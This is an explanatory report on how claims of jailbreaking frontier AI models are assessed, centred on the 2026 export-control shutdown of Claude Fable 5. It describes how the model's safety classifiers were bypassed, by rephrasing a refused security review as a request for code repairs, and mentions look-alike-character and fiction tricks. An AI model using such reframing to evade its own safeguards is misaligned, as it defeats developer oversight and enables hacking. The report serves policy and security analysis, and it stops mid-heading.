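# Alleged jailbreaks and export controls on frontier AI: how claims of circumvention are assessed

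## What a jailbreak is and what an export control is

The most capable AI systems of 2026 can find flaws in software, write working attacks on them and help with laboratory biology. The companies that build these systems and the US government both try to limit who can use these abilities. The companies rely on safeguards, which are the training, filters and account rules that limit how a model on sale can be used. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. The government relies on export controls, a much older body of law that requires sellers to get permission before providing certain goods or know-how to certain foreigners.

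For years, jailbreaks and export controls had little to do with each other. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department responded to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, with an export control order that took the model offline for 18 days. Assessing a claim that someone has circumvented a model's safeguards or an export control requires knowing what the safeguards or control were meant to prevent.

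### The layers around a deployed model

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write answers, code and plans. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which store what the model has learned. Anthropic keeps its models' weights on servers it controls and sells hosted access, which means customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. Because every request passes through Anthropic's systems, the company can put checks between the customer and the model.

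Fable 5 is a well-documented example, though most of the documentation comes from Anthropic. That documentation is good evidence of how the safeguards are meant to work, but weaker evidence of how well they work.

The innermost layer of protection is the model's training to decline dangerous requests, which is encoded in its weights. The next layer consists of safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation. A second, more compute-intensive check runs only on exchanges the probe flags. In this check, a separate language model trained for the task examines the exchange, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

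When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the customer usually sees a notice and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Another classifier covered work on building frontier AI systems.

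Anthropic also limits who can use some models. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. At launch, only vetted partners could use it, mainly through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions are also one model with two sets of safeguards, and organisations apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

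The last layer works after the fact. Some attacks are spread over many requests and can't be recognized from any single exchange, so Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to search it for misuse. Business customers who want no record kept dislike this. In September the company introduced enterprise safeguards. It says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that these can protect customers as well as keeping no data would, while still letting it police malicious use.

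No single layer of safeguards has to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the aim as making any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and using monitoring to catch the ones that succeed.

### What a jailbreak is, and three things it is not

In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards and unblock the behaviour they exist to prevent. The definition requires both a workaround and a result that the developer meant to block. If a classifier fails to notice a dangerous request typed in plain words, that is a worrying error in the classifier, but it isn't a jailbreak because the user didn't use a workaround.

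Stealing a model's weights is different from jailbreaking it, and more serious. A jailbreaker gets answers one conversation at a time from a model the developer still runs, and the developer can train a new classifier that closes the gap for all users at once. A thief can run a copy on their own hardware, where the developer can't screen requests with a classifier, log them, close the account or patch the model. The difference is especially large for Fable 5 because it shares its weights with Mythos 5, so anyone who stole the public model would also have stolen the restricted one.

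Permitted use can look alarming to an outsider. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to debug code, discuss historical vulnerabilities and analyze malware. A Glasswing partner who gets an answer from Mythos 5 that Fable 5 would have withheld is also using the product as intended. A screenshot of a model discussing an attack is therefore weak evidence of a jailbreak unless one knows which version produced it and what that version was supposed to refuse.

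People often also use "jailbreak" for tricks that make a model reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation. Anthropic reasonably leaves these tricks out of its cybersecurity safeguards because it publishes its system prompts anyway.

### The safety margin, and how a block can fail harmlessly

Imagine all the requests about computer security lined up from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. Anthropic sorts them into four bands:

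- benign use, such as debugging or installing patches;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, or finding vulnerabilities that other models and tools can already find;
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (an authorised mock attack) and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw;
- prohibited use, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power grid.

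Anthropic starts blocking requests below the point where serious risk begins, because classifiers make mistakes and a block at exactly that point would let through any harmful request that looked slightly milder than it was. The company accepts that this will turn away a good deal of legitimate work. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that are blocked as a result. It overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

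Anthropic blocks some requests it would be content to answer, because its classifiers cannot reliably tell them apart from worse ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) classes a prompt that gets such a request answered as a minor jailbreak. It also applies the label to some cases that reach ambiguous territory but not the core of harmful behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches that core but unblocks only a specific behaviour there, so an attacker who needs several different steps has to find several different jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with one technique. Developers fear this kind most because it allows large-scale harm without fresh effort for each task.

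Sources define a "universal" jailbreak somewhat differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the word for a technique that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. Anthropic's System Card for Fable 5 uses it for a technique that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. A technique that unblocked hacking but left the biology safeguards intact would be universal by Anthropic's definition, while CNAS would rank it below one that worked in several domains. Whether a tester is said to have found a universal jailbreak can therefore depend on the definition used.

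The word "minor" also needs care, because the developer decides where the margin lies. When Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor, it is an interested party judging a breach of its own safeguards by its own assessment of what they block. The judgement may well be right, and outsiders can test part of it by checking whether weaker models produce the same output.

The line between blocked and permitted requests also changes from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, describes a wider safety margin, adopted because the new model was better at hacking, and fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. It also announces that every user may now have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Some outputs that would have counted as evidence of a bypass in June were therefore a normal feature by September. *Claude Mythos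 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic maintains its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

Neither side's position in the June dispute depended on safeguards being perfect. Anthropic wrote at launch that it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. CNAS explains why: a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, so the boundary it learns is only approximate, and people can find the places where it is wrong. The existence of a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of danger, and what the jailbreak unblocks matters much more.

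### How export control works

Export control starts with the item, regardless of what anyone later does with it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The regulations work in two steps, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns readers not to confuse. The first step is jurisdiction. Almost everything located in the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so is every item of US origin, wherever it is. Some foreign-made goods are also covered, either because they contain enough controlled American parts or because they are the direct product of certain American technology. The direct-product rule is how US law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan. The exclusions include children's picture books and, more relevant here, most published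 software and information.

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive type of item a code and its own restrictions. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence, unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted.

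US export rules sort destination countries into groups. The most important for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A destination's group can determine whether US rules apply to a product at all. A foreign manufacturer can normally use a modest share of controlled American components without bringing the finished product under US rules, but any amount of certain military and space components is enough if the product is bound for a D:5 country.

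The word "export" also covers sending a file abroad. BIS can also require a licence for a reexport, which moves an item from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer, which gives it to a new user within the same foreign country. Goods routed through a third country legally count as exports to their final destination. Diversion is an attempt to evade this rule by declaring one destination or user and supplying another.

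An export can happen without anything leaving the country. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* defines the term as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Showing someone a document or having a conversation with them can be a release. The release counts as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese engineer without a green card reads controlled design files in a California office, the employer has exported the files to China and may have needed a licence first.

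BIS normally changes its rules in public, which takes time. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bureau can act much faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a given item or customer. The requirement binds at once, with no public notice or comment period, and outsiders may never see the evidence behind it. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and Rozenshtein thought the same power was the most likely basis for the order against Fable 5, although the government had not published its reasoning.

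### Chips, weights and hosted access

Three different things can come under control in AI, and a control on one does little about the other two.

Chips are the most familiar target of export controls on AI. Training a leading model, or running one for millions of users, takes very large numbers of specialised processors. Denying a country the best chips, which BIS defines by measures of performance, could slow its companies in building and serving their own models. It doesn't stop those companies from using an American model over the internet, and unless the rules also cover rental, they can hire time on the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. But chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so investigators can count them, and ECRA allows US officials to check on buyers abroad before granting a licence and on the goods after delivery.

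A control on weights targets something closer to theft or careless sharing. Anyone who receives the weights and has enough computing power keeps the capability permanently, without the developer's classifiers and logs. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the actual technology. But a control on them would affect the developer's foreign employees, through the deemed-export rule, rather than ordinary customers, since the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer asks a question. Those employees may include the researchers best placed to repair a faulty safeguard.

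Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to an approved standard and does not deliberately store it in a D:5 country. Knowingly giving someone the means to decrypt it requires the same permission as giving them the technology. The Biden administration added the weights of certain models to the control list as entry 4E091. The entry was still in the EAR text of April 2026, but no one ever enforced it.

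Hosted access is the newest and broadest target of export controls. Blocking it could keep foreign users from getting a model's help with a cyberattack, and could hinder distillation, which needs many of the model's answers. Cutting off access would not prevent theft of the model's weights. It is disputed whether remote use of a model legally counts as an export.

Hosted access is also the only one of the three where a jailbreak matters, which is how a flaw in a filter became a question of trade law. If Fable 5's classifiers work, a foreign user who asks for help with hacking gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was already on sale. If the classifiers fail badly enough, the same user gets Mythos 5, which Anthropic would not sell to the general public in any country. As Rozenshtein points out, the case for shutting out all foreigners depends on which of these is closer to the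 truth, so testers need to assess the classifiers before lawyers assess the case.

### Four questions to ask of any alleged circumvention

Assessing an allegation starts with identifying who made it, because a rival developer, a paid tester, a prosecutor and an anonymous official have different access to the facts and different reasons to speak. In an indictment, for instance, prosecutors set out what they believe they can prove, before any court has weighed their claims.

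The next question is who checked the claim and whether they could reproduce it. Jailbreaks can in principle be reproduced, because a tester who has the prompt can run it again. CNAS wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for frontier models, and the National Security Agency to do this routinely, trying each reported attack and its variants on models from across the industry. Checking a claim about chips is slower, because someone has to trace invoices and serial numbers or visit the building where the servers should be.

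The third question, and the one most often missing from early reports, is the baseline. For a jailbreak, the baseline is what an attacker could already do without it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model jailbroken into finding the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool could, but a model that did the same thing today would give the attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. In an export case, the baseline is the law in force when the shipment left, which determines which items needed a licence, for which destination and which buyer.

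The remedy comes last. A developer can retrain a classifier within weeks, though it will then block more honest users by mistake. A government can demand a licence, withdraw a product from the market or prosecute. These remedies differ greatly in how burdensome they are and whom they affect, and a remedy can be far more or less severe than the verified findings justify.

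## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer, because the Commerce Department had forbidden it to let foreigners use them. A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, prompted the ban. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Few people outside the two companies and the government had read the report during the dispute, and most of what the public knows about its contents comes from Anthropic or from a security expert Anthropic asked to read it.

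### Mistrust before the launch

The company and the government already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A second dispute, over foreign access to the first version of Mythos, had begun only weeks before. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive that model. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that one addition was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable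 5 came out.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the White House's claim that it threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut the firm off without any such threat. If the Post is right about the NSA, part of the government wanted export controls before there was a jailbreak to justify them, and the Amazon report explains less of what followed than it seems to.

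Accounts also differ on whether the government agreed to the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. A person close to the company told Reuters the same and said the government had helped test the model first, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described the government's expectations differently, saying officials had made clear that the release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on frontier models. An administration official also complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the possibility on launch day.

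### How the report reached the government

It isn't clear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. Amazon offers the model to its own cloud customers, which would be reason enough. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private.

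The escalation looks almost accidental in the account that two sources familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan. Amazon's researchers found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-assisted hacking posed to banks. Jassy did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

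Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business makes a much larger claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround giving access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Nothing made public about the Amazon report supports that, and a call to an official doesn't show that the caller had found a workaround. The five companies may well have had findings of their own, or they may have been passing on Amazon's.

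### The order of 12 June

Officials and Anthropic sources give different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without offering details. An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denies that there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. All of these sources are anonymous, and no published record confirms either account.

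The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before anyone outside the United States, or any foreign national inside it, could use either model. The government did not publish the letter, but reporters obtained copies. Dawn, citing Reuters, reported that Lutnick's stated fear was use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Both accounts can be accurate, since Lutnick could name the users he feared without naming the flaw they might exploit. Whether the law allows such an order for a model that customers reach only over the internet is a separate dispute.

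Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. A US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) suggests that the government intended a worldwide shutdown, not just a limit on foreigners. According to the official, Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

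### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic sent her the report privately, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. It complied when they asked for repairs instead. In several further steps, done partly by hand, they turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

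A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a list of its repairs also identifies the flaws. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that this could make the result useful to an attacker. Moussouris doesn't accept that it was a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view the model was working as intended.

Anthropic later reported in its summary that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, a detail that is easy to miss in Moussouris's summary. Anthropic's statement on the night of the shutdown had mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be the same thing under two names, because the usual way to test a repair is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works. The names matter because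 Anthropic classifies exploit writing as high-risk dual use, well above the safety margin, yet it described the reported behaviour as borderline and as routine defensive work.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic argues that the finding was minor because less capable models, given the same problems, could produce the same results. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including those three, GPT-5.4 and four older or smaller Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7).

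If these results are right, the answers in the Amazon report gave an attacker essentially no capability gain. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Kimi is a Chinese model, so a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same answers from it regardless of any American export order. Requests that are blocked on Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, so even if the classifier had worked perfectly, the user might have ended up with the same list of flaws.

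No outsider has publicly confirmed the comparison. Repeating it requires the report but would otherwise be easy, because most of the models are on general sale. Moussouris had the report and wrote in July that other frontier models would find the same bugs, but she doesn't describe running them herself. Anthropic didn't say in its post how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance it received.

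A bigger limitation would remain even if every figure were confirmed. Anthropic compared the models on the flaws that Amazon happened to use, and these were easy. Some were in public catalogues, where a model could have read about them in training, and the researchers had planted the rest. Because the Claude models larger than Haiku can all find these flaws, the comparison gives very little evidence of how much the bypass would have helped someone with harder code. When Fable 5 answers a request itself, it uses the same weights as Mythos 5.

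A different test would have settled the matter: comparing how well Fable 5 with the bypass, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 find unreported flaws in large, well-examined programs. Anthropic would have been right to call the finding minor if the bypassed Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, but the officials would have had a real point if it came close to Mythos 5. Anthropic states flatly that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the evidence in its post covers only the outputs in the report, not everything the technique could produce.

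There are still reasons to think the claim is roughly correct. Kahn notes that Mythos was alarming because it could find several flaws, chain them together and run a whole attack by itself. The reported technique produced repairs and one demonstration, and the researchers had to do some of the work by hand. Asking Fable 5 to assemble a full attack would have been a separate request, giving the classifiers another chance to block it. However, finding unknown flaws is valuable to an attacker even without the later steps. Moussouris's defence of the model is also slightly awkward for Anthropic, because if repair requests are too ordinary to block without harming defenders, attackers can make them too, for any code they choose.

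### The government's case

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, was the person who argued the government's side under his own name. His 13 June post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces in part, is often treated as the official account. Sacks introduced it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand.

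According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails separating a consumer product from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused, saying that the jailbreak wasn't serious. Sacks thought this was absurd because Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and he considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition. In his view, Anthropic had put keeping a consumer model on sale ahead of safety. He said that the administration had acted reluctantly, that its decision was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, and that it would lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

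Unnamed officials said much the same in harsher terms. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Asked why the government had left other companies alone, one official said that no other model on the market exceeded the bar Mythos had set, and that any model that reached it would have to go through the administration first.

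This argument is stronger than Anthropic's supporters tended to acknowledge. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class hacking was too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 made that model available to hundreds of millions of people behind a set of filters, and within three days outsiders had got something past them. An official who believed Anthropic's warnings and had a day to decide could reasonably worry about what else would get through. GPT-5.5 can find the same bugs, but that doesn't fully answer the worry, because there is no stronger model behind GPT-5.5's filters.

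The argument still depends on the bypass having reached or approached Mythos-level ability, and no official has published evidence that it did. The stated reasons also pointed to different remedies. Sacks wanted a patch, but an administration official told Axios on the night of the order that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A patch to Fable 5 would not have met that condition.

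Officials may also have acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, but the evidence for this is very thin. The claim comes from a single unnamed source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), which adds that it was unclear which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Nolan's summary of the same outlet's reporting says the group used the jailbreak that Amazon found. That is a different allegation, because a group could have got into Mythos without a jailbreak, for example through a careless partner. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

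### Anthropic's reply and the open letter

Anthropic denied that it had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 offline within 90 minutes, and that the company never declined to fix a problem. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow, and that the models were still up when Lutnick's letter arrived. An official who had asked for the model to come down could see that response as a refusal, while engineers who hadn't heard what the problem was could see it as a request for information.

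In its statement that night, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It had since reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said that before launch, its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Narrow jailbreaks exist for every model in the industry. The company argued that if one were enough to recall a product, no developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

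Over the weekend, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. About 80 security professionals signed it at first, and about 100 had signed by Monday, including people from Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Zoom. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good at finding flaws" but "not uniquely good", and that they used other models for the same work every day. They said GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could do what the report described. They also said that taking the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind would leave the country less safe.

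The letter is useful evidence about the baseline, since its signatories know what ordinary tools can do. It isn't an independent check of the Amazon report, because Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read it. Their broader claim that there was nothing special to protect also conflicts with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws "more effectively than any other model". Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 is consistent with that statement, because it depends on the safeguards keeping that ability out of reach.

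The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that the government had left GPT-5.5 alone although the same jailbreak worked on it, and that a genuine security rule would apply to everyone. This is slightly imprecise, since according to Anthropic, other public models needed no bypass to find the flaws because nothing was blocking them. The government's treatment was inconsistent if the danger lay in the outputs rather than in the stronger model behind the filter. Deciding between the two depends on the test, which nobody has published.

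### Whether anyone tested before the order

Critics doubted that the government had done any technical work before it acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was based on neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stricter rules for AI, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether security or hostility to Anthropic was driving this one, in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

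At a House budget hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Representative Pramila Jayapal that the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. He also confirmed there had been no interagency review. An "is informed" letter doesn't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence decision does.

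Kessler's answer leaves the timing open. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so any testing in between must have been quick. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, which could mean that Friday or the following week. Politico's reporting, as relayed by Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, suggests that officials felt Amazon's findings already gave them "proof" and were unmoved by Amodei's arguments. CAISI had worked with Anthropic on testing models before release, so it may have already known the safeguards well, but that doesn't show that it had tried the Amazon technique.

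### The talks and the return of Mythos 5

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. Three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, were due to meet Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, and Cairncross joined the session. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday and the controls remained in place. According to press accounts they cite, officials insisted on guardrails that no one could bypass. Anthropic and many outside experts think nobody knows how to build such guardrails, so the demand, taken literally, would have kept Fable 5 offline for good.

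The demand evidently softened, since by 18 June Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that included a shared way of judging when a jailbreak is dangerous. The US official who spoke to Axios says that Anthropic arrived wanting to show it had already solved the problem, and that CAISI and the NSA told it the changes weren't good enough. More fixes followed, and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists.

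On 26 June Lutnick lifted part of the ban, but Fable 5 remained under export controls. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access. Lutnick wrote that he could change the list at any time.

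Releasing Mythos 5 first, though it had fewer safeguards, makes sense if the worry was about unknown users. The government could read the names on the Mythos list, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the order had barred from both models, use Mythos 5 again.

### The new classifier and the terms of release

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. He cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now presented". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

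The visible change was a new safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers only one technique. It is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a determined attacker who knows about it and words the request differently.

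Moussouris was apparently wrong that the behaviour couldn't be fixed in any meaningful sense, but she was right in predicting that any fix would hurt defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and said it would reduce these false alarms over time. It published no false-alarm rate to compare with the 99%. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She wrote that the organisations that most need help will mostly never qualify for Mythos 5, and that they would now get Opus 4.8 more often. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, her complaint is stronger, because the fix took ordinary help away from defenders to deny attackers something they could get elsewhere.

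Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", while the US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had sent Anthropic back to do more. Both accounts might be accurate, since CAISI could have considered the safeguards strong overall and still wanted one gap closed. But if CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the case for pulling the model on 12 June is weaker, and its findings would show by how much. Anthropic's post reports CAISI's verdict in a single sentence with no data. Neither CAISI's results nor the Amazon report appears to have been public when the controls ended.

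Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its replacement safeguards for independent testing, hand over its threat reports before publishing them, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. It is setting up teams and setting aside computing power for joint research, and has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

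Anthropic presented these as commitments it was glad to make, some of them extensions of work it already did, while Lutnick presented them as conditions. According to DW, he said in a letter that Reuters saw that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Neither account mentions a penalty for breaking the commitments. Kessler suggested at the July hearing that the threat of restrictions might serve instead. He said companies now know that BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

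## Deciding what counts as a jailbreak and how severe it is

In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Amazon bypass was, and they had no shared scale for measuring it. Within days of Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and a detailed list of what it wants the model's classifiers to block. The list matters as much as the scale because it determines what counts as a bypass.

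### What Anthropic wants the classifiers to block

The list gives many examples for each of Anthropic's four categories of cyber use. Writing a wiper, a program that destroys data, is prohibited. Anthropic prohibits tasks that would help attackers far more than defenders, though it admits that defenders regularly do some of them, such as evading antivirus software. Breaking out of a virtual machine is high-risk dual use. Both security testers and criminals do this, and the request alone rarely shows whether the person has the owner's permission. Anthropic says it will block such work until it can better limit it to people it trusts. Testing the protocols that encrypt web traffic is low-risk dual use, which Anthropic often allows but also often blocks as part of the safety margin. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, and any block there is probably a false alarm.

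Finding vulnerabilities can fall into several risk categories. Repairing a simple or already identified flaw is benign. Finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and finding one that other widely available models can't is high-risk. Anthropic doesn't block all of this work because of a long-held view in the security profession, shared by the US government, that reporting flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic treats exploits more strictly and aims to block automated exploit writing.

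This rule works better for judging an answer afterwards than for running a classifier. When a user asks Fable 5 to check some code, nobody knows whether the code contains a flaw or whether a rival model would find it. The classifier has to rely on cues such as the wording of the request, which may be why Amazon's researchers succeeded by asking for repairs after Fable 5 had refused a security review. The rule also means that a request can move to a milder category when another company releases a better model.

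Within days of the launch, a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safety controls by manipulating prompts. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed the classifiers, Daily Security Review reports in *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. The researcher was probably the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, whose tricks included look-alike characters and fictional stories, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* If the model produced only material that Anthropic doesn't try to block, the company is right by its own definition, however alarming the output looked. But a developer could give the same answer even if its list of blocked uses were far too short.

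### From four scores to one grade

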